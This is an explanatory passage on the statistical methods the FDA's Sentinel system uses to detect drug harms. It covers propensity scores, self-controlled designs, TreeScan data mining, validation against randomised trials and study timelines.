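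Stratification keeps every patient in the analysis. Researchers divide the patients into bands of similar scores, often five, and compare the drugs within each band. In this example, both drugs have a 4% risk in the upper band and a 1% risk in the lower one. The Mantel–Haenszel formula, used earlier to combine results from different partners, can also combine the bands, and again gives a ratio of 1.

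Weighting also keeps everyone, but counts some patients more heavily than others. Each patient on the new drug gets a weight of 1/e(x), and each patient on the old drug gets 1/(1 − e(x)). The 2,000 ulcer patients on the old drug each count as five people. After weighting, each drug has 20,000 patients, half of them with a past ulcer, and 500 bleeds, so the risk is 2.5% on both. Extreme scores can make the result unstable. A patient who took the new drug despite a score of 0.01 counts as 100 people, so one bleed in that patient can swing the result.

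With only one characteristic to account for, researchers could compare ulcer patients with other ulcer patients. The score is valuable when there are many, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics make more than a million combinations, and most would contain nobody to compare. A statistical model, usually a logistic regression, reduces each patient's characteristics to one number.

After using the score, researchers check whether the groups are alike. The usual measure is the standardised difference, the gap between two group averages divided by their typical spread. For past ulcers in the table, it is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 before matching and 0 after. *Risk of hydroxychloroquine alone and in combination with azithromycin*, a large international study of hydroxychloroquine in rheumatoid arthritis, divided patients into five bands and treated any standardised difference above 0.1 as a worrying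 imbalance.

The people who choose which characteristics go into the model can overlook some, so Sentinel's tool includes an automated option, the high-dimensional propensity score. It searches the codes for variables linked to the drug or the harm and ranks them by how much confounding they could cause. Some of these variables stand in for things that claims don't record. For example, frailty has no billing code of its own, but having an oxygen tank at home is a good sign of it. Connolly and colleagues report that when fewer than 50 patients on the drug have had the event, as is common soon after approval, the ranking works better if it uses only each variable's link with the drug.

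In a test on nine pairs of drugs and outcomes whose relationship was already known, the prototype of Sentinel's matching tool gave results of about the expected direction and size. This is encouraging, but the score can balance the groups only on traits that were recorded and on unrecorded traits that correlate with them. Random assignment in a trial balances the other traits too, on average.

### Pooling the comparison without sharing patients' rows

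Propensity scores also help protect privacy. A data partner can calculate scores for its own patients, then send the Operations Center each patient's score, treatment and outcome under a random identifier, without sharing the hundred or so medical details used to calculate the score. The partner still has to send one row of data per patient. Connolly and colleagues describe a demonstration of this method at four data partners.

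Partners can avoid even that. *Data integration in causal inference* describes methods in which each partner groups or matches its patients by score and shares only the counts. A hazard ratio needs slightly more than a total, because people leave the study at different times. Each time someone bleeds, the partner records which drug that person was taking and how many patients on each drug it was still following at that moment. Suppose there were n₁ on the new drug and n₀ on the old one. If the true hazard ratio is h, the chance that the person who bled was on the new drug is

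h × n₁ ÷ (h × n₁ + n₀).

With 900 patients on the new drug and 1,000 on the old, the chance that a bleed occurs in a patient on the new drug is 47% if the drugs are equally risky and 64% if the new one doubles the risk. For every bleed at every partner, the Center takes the probability that it would occur in the drug group where it did. It multiplies these probabilities together and finds the risk ratio, h, that makes the product largest. The standard model for matched groups, kept separate by partner, uses only these numbers, so the Center gets the same answer as it would from all the patients' individual records.

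More simply, each partner can calculate its own hazard ratio and send only that, with its margin of error. The Center then averages the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Privacy-protecting estimation of adjusted risk ratios using modified Poisson regression* notes that such averaging generally gives only an approximate result, whereas its own method, which uses more detailed summaries, matched the full patient-level analysis. The approximation is likely to be worst for rare harms, because a small partner may have no cases among patients taking one of the drugs and so no usable ratio.

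A partner with few new users may also have too little data to estimate the score using a model with many characteristics. In 2016, Connolly and colleagues listed the best way to handle this as an open question.

### Comparing people with themselves

Sometimes there is no good comparison group. Older people who get a vaccine differ from those who refuse it in so many ways that a score may not make the two groups comparable. Sentinel can then use a self-controlled risk interval, which includes only people who received the treatment. It compares how often the harm occurs in a risk window, soon after treatment, with how often it occurs in a control window, when the treatment should have no effect.

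Take an invented vaccine and a suspicion that it causes seizures. The risk window is days 1 to 7 after the injection and the control window is days 15 to 35. Among all the people vaccinated, 12 have a seizure in the risk window and 8 in the control window. Since the windows differ in length, the study compares events per day:

rate ratio = (12 ÷ 7) ÷ (8 ÷ 21) = 4.5.

At the control window's rate, 7 days would have produced about 8 × 7 ÷ 21 = 2.7 seizures. There were 12, so the vaccine appears to have caused about 9.3 extra seizures. If 400,000 people had the injection, that is about one extra seizure per 43,000 people.

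Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the vaccine did nothing, each of the 20 seizures would have a 7 in 28 chance of falling in the risk window, and 12 or more would fall there by chance in about one in 1,000 studies. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 11.

Each person is compared with themselves, so anything that stays the same over those five weeks cancels out. That includes sex, genes, income and chronic illness, whether or not anyone recorded them. *Assessment of Herpes Zoster Risk Among Recipients of COVID-19 Vaccine* gives another reason to use a self-controlled design. It doesn't need an unvaccinated group, which would have been hard to identify because US claims often lacked a record of COVID-19 vaccination and many people who looked unvaccinated had been vaccinated.

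The gap between the windows keeps a lingering effect of the treatment from raising the control rate. Researchers choose the length of the windows to suit the harm they are studying. *Cardiovascular, Neurological, and Immunological Adverse Events and the 23-Valent Pneumococcal Polysaccharide Vaccine* studied older adults and mostly compared days 1 to 28 after vaccination with days 57 to 112. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, it used a risk window of days 0 to 2.

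A risk window that is too long can make an effect look smaller than it is. If all 9.3 extra seizures happened in the first two days, a two-day risk window would give a rate ratio of about 13. A 28-day window, with the control window moved later, would add weeks of background seizures and lower the ratio to about 1.9.

The design does not control for anything that changes from week to week. If doctors give a vaccine as flu season begins, a rise in fevers and seizures may be due to flu rather than the vaccine. *A comparison of estimators from self-controlled case series* (Takeuchi, Shinozaki and Matsuyama, 2018) examines how changing risk factors and time trends can bias methods of this kind.

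Often the biggest problem is that people start a drug because they are unwell, and the illness itself may cause the suspected harm. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* describes a study of heart attacks in people taking proton pump inhibitors, a class of heartburn drugs. The pain of a coming heart attack can feel like heartburn, so some people may have started the drug because of it. When the researchers divided the result by the corresponding ratio for another class of heartburn drugs, the apparent risk disappeared.

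This remedy can also remove real effects. *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested a closely related design on common antibiotics in US commercial claims. The design gave the correct result for 73% of known side effects and 68% of outcomes that the drugs are known not to cause. Adding comparison drugs reduced confounding but made the method miss more known side effects. A self-controlled result on its own is therefore fairly weak evidence when the drug treats an illness that comes and goes.

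The design works best for harms that begin suddenly and end quickly, such as seizures. *Current Approaches to Vaccine Safety Using Observational Data* warns that the design works less well for events that do not clearly and rapidly resolve. The design would be nearly useless for a cancer that grows for years, because no one could say which window it belonged to.

### Is the diagnosis real?

Both designs count events. Researchers identify these events with an outcome algorithm, a rule such as "a hospital stay with gastrointestinal bleeding as the main diagnosis". The rule can count a bleed that never happened, because a doctor may enter the diagnosis code while investigating a suspected bleed.

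To test the rule, researchers take a sample of the patients it flags, obtain their medical charts and have clinicians judge whether the event happened. The share of these patients whose event is confirmed is the positive predictive value, or PPV. If 100 flagged patients have readable charts and 85 of them bled, the PPV is 85%. Reading charts is slow, so when the FDA reviewed the schizophrenia drug clozapine, it used software that searches doctors' notes to help check patients who had developed a shortage of white blood cells.

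False cases usually make a harm look smaller. Suppose 10,000 people take each painkiller and the new one doubles the risk, causing 40 bleeds against 20. If the rule also flags 20 people in each group who never bled, the study counts 60 against 40, and the ratio drops from 2 to 1.5. Missed cases distort the ratio less. A stricter rule that flags no false cases but misses half the real ones in both groups gives 20 against 10. The ratio is still 2, but the study finds only 10 extra bleeds instead of 20.

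That is a reason to prefer strict rules. The dabigatran study, for example, counted a heart attack only if it was the main diagnosis for a hospital stay. But errors that differ between the groups can push the ratio in either direction. If doctors are nervous about a new drug and order more tests for the people taking it, they will find more bleeds in that group even if the drug is harmless.

A PPV also depends on how common the illness is among the people in the study. Suppose a rule catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 people without the illness. If 1% of patients have the illness, the PPV is 89%. If only 0.1% have it, the same rule has a PPV of 44%, because it catches fewer real cases but wrongly flags about as many people.

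The FDA has applied this reasoning strictly. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that an algorithm for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, had a PPV of 90% in testing. The confidence interval was 81.7% to 98.3%, consistent with about 50 checked cases. The agency still decided that it needed either a chart review or an algorithm developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, who would be taking the drugs in question. Between 2022 and 2024, ARIA could not study 25 safety concerns at least partly because no validated algorithm existed.

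### Checking for differences that nobody recorded

Propensity scores cannot adjust for differences that the data don't record, but researchers can look for signs of them. One way is to repeat the study with a negative control, an outcome that the drug cannot plausibly cause. If the new painkiller also appears to raise the rate of ingrown toenails, the two groups probably differ in health or in how often they see a doctor, and the same difference may explain the bleeds.

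With many negative controls, researchers can estimate the bias in a study and adjust the main result for it. The hydroxychloroquine study did this with a method called empirical calibration. If the estimates for outcomes that should show no effect cluster around 1.1 instead of 1, or scatter more widely than chance would explain, the method shifts the main result and widens its confidence interval to match. This assumes that the bias in the controls resembles the bias in the main result, which is hard to prove.

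*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) compared claims studies with randomised trials and included 35 control outcomes. Some were harms that a drug is known to cause or prevent, and others should have shown no difference. The claims data gave the expected result for 83% of them. In one failure, patients who started one anti-clotting drug after a heart problem were hospitalised with pneumonia 17% less often than patients who started another, though the two drugs should not differ in their effect on pneumonia. The patients on the first drug may have been healthier to begin with.

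A failed control suggests that the main result may be wrong, but does not prove it. Six controls failed in that project, and in five of those cases the main result still agreed closely with the trial.

Another check, bias analysis, asks how strong a hidden difference would have to be to produce the result. If a hidden factor multiplies the risk by r, and a share p₁ of patients on the new drug and p₀ on the old drug have it, it distorts the risk ratio by a factor of

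(1 + p₁(r − 1)) ÷ (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

Suppose smoking doubles the risk of a bleed, and 40% of patients on the new drug smoke compared with 20% on the old. Even if the two drugs carried the same risk, bleeds would be 1.17 times as common on the new one (1.4 ÷ 1.2). Smoking could therefore explain an observed ratio of 1.15. It could explain a ratio of 2 only if every patient on the new drug smoked and nobody on the old one did.

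Sentinel has tried a more realistic version on varenicline and bupropion, two drugs that help people stop smoking. Claims do not reliably show suicidal thoughts, body weight, blood pressure or how much a person has smoked, any of which could affect the results. Researchers had medical records with these details for some of the patients. They kept the real patients and their real combinations of illnesses, added simulated outcomes with a known drug effect, and checked whether an analysis using only claims could recover that effect. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the remaining bias was close to zero for both psychiatric hospital stays and major heart problems. This is reassuring about the details researchers could measure in some patients, but it can't rule out bias from a factor that nobody recorded.

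Self-controlled studies get less of this checking. *Core Concepts: Self-Controlled Designs in Pharmacoepidemiology* notes that researchers have rarely applied bias analysis or negative controls to them, partly because the available tools are designed for studies that compare two groups of people.

### Do the answers match randomised trials?

The most direct test is to use claims data to answer a question that a randomised trial has already answered. Wang and Schneeweiss did this in RCT-DUPLICATE, an FDA-funded project. The team imitated 32 trials with the same cohort design that Sentinel uses, drawing on two commercial claims databases and one from Medicare. For each trial, they copied the entry criteria as closely as they could, compared new users of the two treatments, and matched them on a propensity score built from more than 100 characteristics. They registered every protocol publicly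 before looking at the results.

The team measured agreement in several ways. The simplest was the correlation between the trials' results and the claims results. They also asked whether the two studies led to the same conclusion about statistical significance, and whether the claims estimate fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Finally, they divided the difference between the two estimates by its standard error,

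z = (trial estimate − claims estimate) ÷ √(trial variance + claims variance),

and counted the pair as agreeing if z was between −1.96 and 1.96, the range that chance would usually produce. (The estimates here are mostly logarithms of hazard ratios.)

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 loose imitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.64–0.91) | 0.93 (0.79–0.97) | 0.53 (0.00–0.83) |
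| Same conclusion on significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Claims estimate inside the trial's interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference within the range of chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The measure based on statistical significance is lenient, since its 75% includes 19% where the claims study met the trial's standard for "no worse than the comparator" but seemed to show that the drug was better. The z test is easy to pass when a study is imprecise. The overall correlation depends heavily on a few trials, since removing one or two possible outliers moved it to values between 0.44 and 0.86.

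The individual trials show more clearly what adjustment can do and where it fails.

| Trial | Condition | Trial's hazard ratio | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT | Lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
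| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

In LEADER, an unadjusted comparison made the drug appear to prevent 43% of heart attacks and similar events. Matching reduced that to 18%, close to the 13% in the trial. In SAVOR-TIMI, matching removed only part of the error. The trial had compared a drug with a placebo, but patients don't fill prescriptions for placebos, so the team substituted an older and much cheaper class of diabetes drugs. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected problems with this comparison, because claims contain little about income, and people who get an expensive drug may be wealthier and healthier.

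The worst mismatch was with the IMPACT trial, which found that an inhaler reduced flare-ups of lung disease. The claims data suggested that it increased them, and both results were statistically significant. But the two studies measured somewhat different effects, because patients entering the trial had to stop their existing treatment. Stopping can itself cause flare-ups, and doctors do not normally require it.

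This is the main argument for separating close imitations from loose ones. The team called an imitation loose if, for example, the trial started treatment in hospital, where these claims do not record drugs, or if the drug took a long time to work. Heyard and colleagues later analyzed 29 of the pairs in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*. They found that three such differences explained much of the disagreement: starting treatment in hospital, stopping existing treatment on entry, and a delayed effect.

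The explanation is plausible but not conclusive. The team separated close imitations from loose ones after seeing the difficulties, and loose imitations may have worse confounding as well as address a different question. The team also chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so the overall agreement is probably better than it would be for a typical question. Stronger evidence comes from CAROLINA and another trial, PRONOUNCE, which were still running when the team registered its protocols and produced its estimates. Both predictions agreed with the trial results on every measure, but two trials are a small sample.

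A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Wang), has since found weaker agreement. It covered 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. One outlier, which measured deaths at 25 days instead of the trial's 30, lowered the overall figure considerably. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so some researchers may have published only their successes.

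The most relevant finding for Sentinel is that the imitations that relied on claims data alone produced ratios that were, on average, 11% lower than the trials' (0.89, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.98). A lower ratio makes a drug look better than it did in the trial, because harms appear smaller and benefits larger, although Wang and colleagues call this underestimating the treatment effect. Most of these trials tested whether a treatment worked, and errors in studies of unexpected harms may be different. If the same error did apply, a drug that doubles the risk of a heart attack would still look harmful, but a drug that raises the risk by 10% would show a ratio of 1.10 × 0.89, or 0.98, and look harmless.

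## How does it search for harms nobody suspected?

The designs described so far start from a suspected harm, such as stomach bleeding. To look for harms nobody suspected, Sentinel uses TreeScan, free software that checks tens of thousands of diagnoses at once for any that occur unusually often after people take a drug. The FDA tried it on three drugs in 2022 and then made it part of its routine work. The agency has reported scans of eight drugs, and none of these scans has led it to a new harm.

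If researchers tested 83,000 diagnoses separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 4,000 would look suspicious by chance. TreeScan avoids this by scoring every diagnosis and comparing the scores with how high the top score would be if the drug did nothing.

### Arranging the diagnoses in a tree

*Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data-Mining* (Maro, Dashevsky and Kulldorff, 2017) describes a tree with 18 body systems at the top and 6,551 diagnosis codes, the leaves, at the bottom. Simple and complex febrile seizures, for example, are separate leaves on a branch for convulsions. The software tests every leaf and every branch, 7,306 nodes in all. Testing the branches helps because doctors may record the same harm under several codes. Each code might then have too few cases to stand out, even when the branch that combines them has enough.

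Researchers prune the tree before they use it. Maro and her co-authors removed pregnancy and routine check-ups, cancers (which are unlikely to appear within weeks) and common minor complaints such as fever. They also counted only new illnesses, so they excluded a seizure if the patient had a related diagnosis in the previous 183 days. Sentinel's pilots used a much larger tree, with about 83,000 outcomes, according to Maro's *Signal Identification Studies in Sentinel* (2024). At that scale nobody can check every code against patients' charts, so a scan counts many diagnoses whose accuracy is unknown.

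### Scoring a diagnosis

Suppose that 5 people on a drug would normally develop some illness during the study, and 12 do. Under the Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare events, the probability of c cases when the expected number is μ is

e^(−μ) × μ^c ÷ c!

The expected number that fits the data best is c itself. TreeScan divides the probability under that best fit by the probability under μ, then takes the logarithm. The factorials cancel, which leaves the log-likelihood ratio:

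LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ).

For c = 12 and μ = 5, the score is −7 + 12 × ln(2.4), or about 3.5. Since e^3.5 is about 33, seeing 12 cases is about 33 times as probable if the true expected number is 12 as if it is 5. A node with no excess scores zero because the scan is designed to detect harms, not benefits. The score depends on the number of cases as well as the ratio of observed to expected cases, so 120 cases against an expected 50 would score about 35.

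For matched cohorts, Sentinel uses a different version, the unconditional Bernoulli form. Here researchers don't know the expected number, only how many cases occurred in the comparison group. If the groups are matched one to one and the drugs are equally risky, each case has a probability p of ½ of falling in the study drug's group. With c cases on the study drug and n on the comparator, the score is

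LLR = c ln(c ÷ (p(c + n))) + n ln(n ÷ ((1 − p)(c + n))).

Twelve cases against the comparator's 5 now give a score of only 1.5, because the 5 is also subject to chance, whereas the Poisson calculation treated it as exact. The same formula works for a self-controlled study, where p is the risk window's share of the total days.

"Unconditional" means that p comes from the study design. A conditional version instead calculates p from the data, as the share of all diagnoses on the tree that fall in the risk window. This helps when people see doctors more often after a treatment for reasons unrelated to it. In the vaccine data that Maro and colleagues used, young people had 27,714 new diagnoses in the four weeks after vaccination, compared with an expected 19,498. The extra diagnoses probably came from follow-up visits after a routine check-up. When the researchers simulated a harmless vaccine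 given to a million people, with a 10% rise in all diagnoses afterwards, the unconditional version raised a false alarm 41% of the time and the conditional version 6%.

### Allowing for thousands of comparisons

TreeScan takes the highest score anywhere on the tree as its test statistic. No formula gives the distribution of that maximum, so the software simulates it:

1. It keeps the total number of cases for each diagnosis but assigns every case at random to the drug or the comparator, with probability p, as if the drug had no effect.
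2. It scores every node in this simulated data set and records the highest score.
3. It repeats the process thousands of times, typically 9,999 or 99,999.
4. It ranks the real score among the simulated maximums.

A score that ranks 430th out of 10,000 has an adjusted p-value of 0.043. If the drug causes no harm and the groups are comparable, the entire scan has a 5% chance of producing at least one alert.

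In *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals*, Fralick, Kulldorff and colleagues (2021) tried the method on canagliflozin, a diabetes drug with known harms. Using commercial insurance claims from the drug's first two and a half years on sale, they compared it with two other classes of diabetes drug. The scan flagged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, among hospital and emergency diagnoses. Because they matched each canagliflozin patient with up to four others, similar case counts in the table can mean quite different rates.

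| Comparison and diagnosis | Cases: canagliflozin | Cases: comparator | Rate ratio | LLR | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPP-4 inhibitors: ketoacidosis, all codes | 66 | 60 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 0.043 |
| DPP-4 inhibitors: ketoacidosis, type 2 code | 41 | 32 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.230 |
| GLP-1 drugs: ketoacidosis, all codes | 92 | 53 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 0.0006 |
| GLP-1 drugs: ketoacidosis, type 2 code | 56 | 30 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 0.032 |

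The second row shows that searching so widely makes it harder for any one diagnosis to stand out. If ketoacidosis had been the only diagnosis tested, its score of 6.6 would have been strong evidence, since chance produces a score that high in roughly one in 7,000 studies. With thousands of diagnoses tested, a score that high was not unusual. The broader node in the first row had a smaller rate ratio but more cases, and it crossed the threshold.

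### The three pilots of 2022

The FDA chose drugs for its pilots from new medicines approved between 2017 and 2019 and some biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, a drug needed at least 25,000 new users, and the FDA also considered its known safety profile, any earlier signals, how patients took it, and whether a suitable comparison was available.

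| Drug | Comparison | Size | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semaglutide (Ozempic), for diabetes | Sitagliptin, another diabetes drug | 134,007 matched pairs | Nausea and vomiting, diarrhoea, constipation, stomach pain, obesity, weight loss, metabolic problems, sleep apnoea |
| Erenumab (Aimovig), for preventing migraine | Other periods in the same patients | 63,412 or 77,152 patients, depending on the time windows | Constipation, headache, abnormal scans of the nervous system, "other specified cerebrovascular disease", sepsis, pneumonia, cough, COVID-19 |
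| Filgrastim-sndz (Zarxio), for raising white blood cell counts | Neupogen, the original product | 43,009 matched pairs | Arthritis in several joints, leg pain, nerve disorders |

An alert is only a prompt to look further. A scan uses one propensity score for every diagnosis on the tree, so it can't account for the particular risk factors of each one. *Signal Detection and Refinement Activities within FDA's Sentinel System* (Maro, 2023) explains that reviewers first check whether the drug's label or the medical literature already mentions the problem. They then check whether the diagnosis could be the reason a doctor prescribed the drug, or an illness the patient already had that a doctor recorded late.

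These checks were enough to explain the alerts for semaglutide. Some were for problems already listed on its label, and the rest were for conditions common among people likely to take it. Doctors were prescribing the drug for weight loss as well as diabetes, which would explain the alerts for obesity and sleep apnoea. Perfect adjustment for confounding would have removed those alerts, so they also show the limits of a general-purpose score.

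For erenumab, the infections and cough most likely came from a COVID-19 outbreak, which a self-controlled study can't correct for. Headaches and scans are unsurprising in people with migraine. The cerebrovascular alert was more worrying, so reviewers used the Patient Episode Profile Retrieval tool to read individual patients' histories of medical visits and prescriptions. They concluded that erenumab was unlikely to be the cause. The FDA decided that none of the alerts needed further action, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Aimovig (Erenumab) & Signal Identification*. The published summaries give no specific explanation for the constipation.

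The FDA took no action on the filgrastim alerts either. It has not published an explanation for each alert, but the overall counts are reassuring. Patients on the biosimilar had 443,041 of the scan's 892,259 outcomes (49.7%), very close to the half that researchers would expect if the products were equally safe.

### Routine scans

The FDA next scanned five more widely used drugs:

- dupilumab, for eczema and asthma;
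- risankizumab and guselkumab, both for psoriasis and related conditions;
- baloxavir, for influenza;
- a combination of bictegravir, emtricitabine and tenofovir alafenamide, for HIV.

For risankizumab, Sentinel ran several scans, because each design can miss harms that another might find. One compared 16,096 matched pairs of new users of risankizumab and guselkumab. Another compared the 28 days after patients started risankizumab with an earlier 28 days in the same patients. Neither raised an alert. A third kind, the tree-temporal scan, searched the first 183 days for any cluster of days when a diagnosis was unusually common. It found gallstones at about 15 times the usual rate on days 9 to 11.

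A rise confined to three days is odd for gallstones, which usually take much longer to form. Reviewers read the patients' histories and concluded that the codes came from orders for imaging during hospital stays for more serious problems. *Enhancing Drug Safety Surveillance* (Michnick, Herity and colleagues, 2025) reported this result and the matching searches for guselkumab, which produced no alerts.

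The baloxavir scan compared the drug with oseltamivir, an older influenza treatment. In one secondary analysis, acute bronchitis was 9% more common with baloxavir, with an adjusted p-value of 0.01. The reviewers did not consider this a safety signal. With enough cases, a scan can flag a difference so small that slight confounding could explain it.

Results from all the scans largely matched what trials had already shown about the drugs. In its September 2025 assessment, the Sentinel Operations Center counted two analyses whose alerts had led the FDA to open a formal signal review. Staff closed both reviews at the first stage, pre-evaluation, in which they decide whether the existing information justifies a full investigation. They then went back to monitoring reports and the medical literature. The assessment does not name the drugs or the suspected harms.

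### Were there no surprises, or did the scans miss them?

One explanation for the low yield is that these drugs had no large undiscovered harms left. The FDA chose widely used products, and most had been on sale for several years when it scanned them, so doctors and regulators had had time to notice the more obvious problems. The semaglutide scan, for instance, covered four years of data. Eight drugs is also a small sample. Even if 31% of such scans would uncover a new harm, eight scans would have about a 5% chance of finding none (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

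The other explanation is that the scans can't detect rare harms. In the canagliflozin test, a score had to reach about 8 to count as an alert. If a one-to-one matched scan has a similar threshold, an alert requires at least 12 cases on the drug, even with none on the comparator, because 11 cases would score 7.6 (11 × ln 2) and 12 would score 8.3. Among 25,000 pairs, 12 cases is a risk of about 1 in 2,100. Among the 16,096 pairs in the risankizumab scan, it is about 1 in 1,300. A trial of 3,000 patients that records no cases can rule out a similar risk, about 1 in 1,000.

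Simulations support this concern. Maro and colleagues added a known number of extra cases to simulated vaccine data and checked how often TreeScan raised an alert. The table gives the results for a harm that affects an extra 1 in 10,000 people.

| People vaccinated | Fainting (311 expected cases per million) | Low platelet count (8 per million) | Lupus (1.4 per million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
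| 100,000 | 7% | 67% | 94% |
| 200,000 | 13% | 99% | 100% |
| 500,000 | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 million | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The same number of extra cases is harder to spot when the illness is common, but even a very rare illness stands out only after several cases. When 100,000 people received the vaccine and it harmed 1 in 20,000 of them, there were about five extra cases, and the chance of an alert was below 10% for all three illnesses. When it harmed 1 in 2,000, the chance was at least 99%.

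Most of the Sentinel scans with published sizes included fewer than 100,000 patients on the drug, so the top row is the most relevant. The comparison is rough because the simulation used young people and short time windows. Older patients followed for months would have more background illness, which would make many harms harder to detect. The larger scans are good evidence against a common, short-term harm that everyone had missed, but they provide little evidence about one that affects 1 in 20,000 patients. Doctors' reports may still be more useful for finding harms that rare.

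Detection also depends on the risk window. In the simulation, a scan of a million vaccinated people had a 90% chance of detecting 100 extra cases of fainting spread over 28 days. With a 7-day risk window, most of the extra cases fell in the control window and the chance dropped to 6%. The tree-temporal scan doesn't require choosing a single window, but testing so many windows makes a harm harder to detect, and it found the same one 59% of the time. None of these self-controlled scans can detect a risk that rises and stays high. The risankizumab scans covered 183 days, so they would also miss a heart risk like the one in the Vioxx trial, which first appeared after 18 months.

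The canagliflozin test gives some support to both explanations. The scan found ketoacidosis with about 45,000 people on the drug in one comparison and 56,000 in the other. When Fralick and colleagues added diagnoses from ordinary clinic visits, the scan also found genital infections, another known side effect. But it did not flag fractures or amputations, which researchers have also linked to the drug. The average follow-up was only about 19 weeks, which may have been too short to detect either.

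The published literature can make the method look more productive than Sentinel's experience suggests. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that 33 of 44 studies reported statistically significant results, but only two of the 44 used Sentinel's data. A significant result also need not be a new harm. If significance were the standard, the semaglutide pilot would count as a success.

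A larger population would help, and the Poisson version might too. Maro, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Power for Postlicensure Medical Product Safety Data Mining*, calculated that the Poisson version had at least a 98% chance of detecting an extra 1 case per 10,000 among 500,000 people, for every outcome they tested. In the Bernoulli simulation, the chance for fainting was 43%. One likely reason for the difference is that the Poisson version treats the expected number of cases as known, which is reasonable only if researchers have plenty of reliable background data.

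The choice matters especially for pregnancy, where the number of women taking any one drug is often small. Sentinel left pregnancy outcomes out of its three pilots and out of the risankizumab, guselkumab and baloxavir scans. Li and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation of drug use in pregnancy whose researchers preferred the Poisson version for its sensitivity. They also cite a simulation in which the same version could give inaccurate alerts and too many false alarms in small samples. Researchers may have to drop the rarest outcomes from the scan, because with no background cases they have no expected number to compare against.

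## How quickly can it give an answer?

Once enough people have taken a drug and their bills have come in, Sentinel researchers can compare it with another drug in about six months. Getting to that point can take years. The FDA approved ustekinumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for Crohn's disease in September 2016 and planned a Sentinel study of serious infections. The study finished in 2023 or 2024.

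The FDA mostly waits for patients to start the drug and for harms to develop. Its staff then need time to weigh the results, while computing adds little to the delay. The agency can get an earlier warning by testing the data repeatedly as they accumulate, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the agency needs a stricter threshold for flagging a harm.

### How long each step takes

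Some of the most detailed timings come from demonstration projects in the smaller network that links medical records to claims. In slides for the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Sixteenth Annual Sentinel Initiative Public Workshop* (2024), the Innovation Center reported how long it took to compare rates of acute pancreatitis between people starting one class of diabetes drug and people starting another.

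| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Refreshing the data | 60–90 days |
| Writing, refining and clearing the protocol | 90–120 days |
| Running the analysis | About 30 days |
| Reporting | About 30 days |

The total is 150 to 180 days, excluding the refresh, which serves many studies at once. Agreeing on the protocol with the FDA took more than half of that time, though the Center thought it could shorten this step for urgent questions. The total would be higher if researchers didn't already have a tested method of identifying pancreatitis.

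Smaller jobs are quicker. Researchers took 60 days to do a chart review using software that helped them find and read the relevant notes, and the Center expected 30 to 90 days in routine use. Checking whether a claims study of two stop-smoking drugs had balanced the groups for suicidal thoughts took about 90 days, but the Center could save up to 45 of those by doing the check alongside the main study.

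These projects were meant to test methods, so their timings are only a rough guide to how long an ordinary claims study takes. A study in the main network can use ready-made programs and skip extracting facts from doctors' notes, but more partners have to run it.

The refresh matters because claims arrive late and unevenly. Pharmacies usually bill an insurer as they hand over the drug, while hospitals bill after the patient has gone home, and insurers may query or correct the bill. The newest data can therefore show that a patient received a painkiller but not yet that she bled. This makes a new drug look safer than it is, because so much of its use is recent. Researchers can leave out the latest months, but then they have to wait longer for an answer.

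For urgent questions, the FDA has the Rapid Sentinel Distributed Database, a part of the main database that partners refresh more often. It used this database and the TriNetX records to look at the methotrexate shortage in 2023. Fast data suited that question because answering it required only a count of the people still getting the drug.

### Waiting for enough patients

The number of patients a study needs depends mainly on how many of them will suffer the harm. For two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of h at the usual 5% level requires a total of about

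31.4 ÷ (ln h)²

events, where 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)². If the new drug doubles the risk, the study needs about 65 events.

If a harm affects 2 in 1,000 people a year on the old drug and 4 in 1,000 on the new one, researchers need about 10,900 person-years of treatment in each group to detect the difference. At an average of six months of treatment per patient, each group needs about 22,000 new users. If 500 suitable patients start the new drug each month, finding enough of them takes nearly four years, so cutting the analysis from 30 days to a week would make almost no difference. Detecting a 50% increase in risk instead of a doubling would require about 76,000 users per group.

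Even a large network can have few suitable patients. The Innovation Center estimated how many suitable patients it would find among 20 million people for a study of a recently approved drug. It used the diabetes drug canagliflozin as a model and assumed six months of follow-up.

| | Drug for diabetes | Drug for rheumatoid arthritis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the condition | 1,530,000 | 170,000 |
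| Taking the new drug | 26,010 | 2,890 |
| Meeting the study's entry rules | 10,404 | 1,156 |
| Cases of a common harm (5 per 100 a year) | 260 | 29 |
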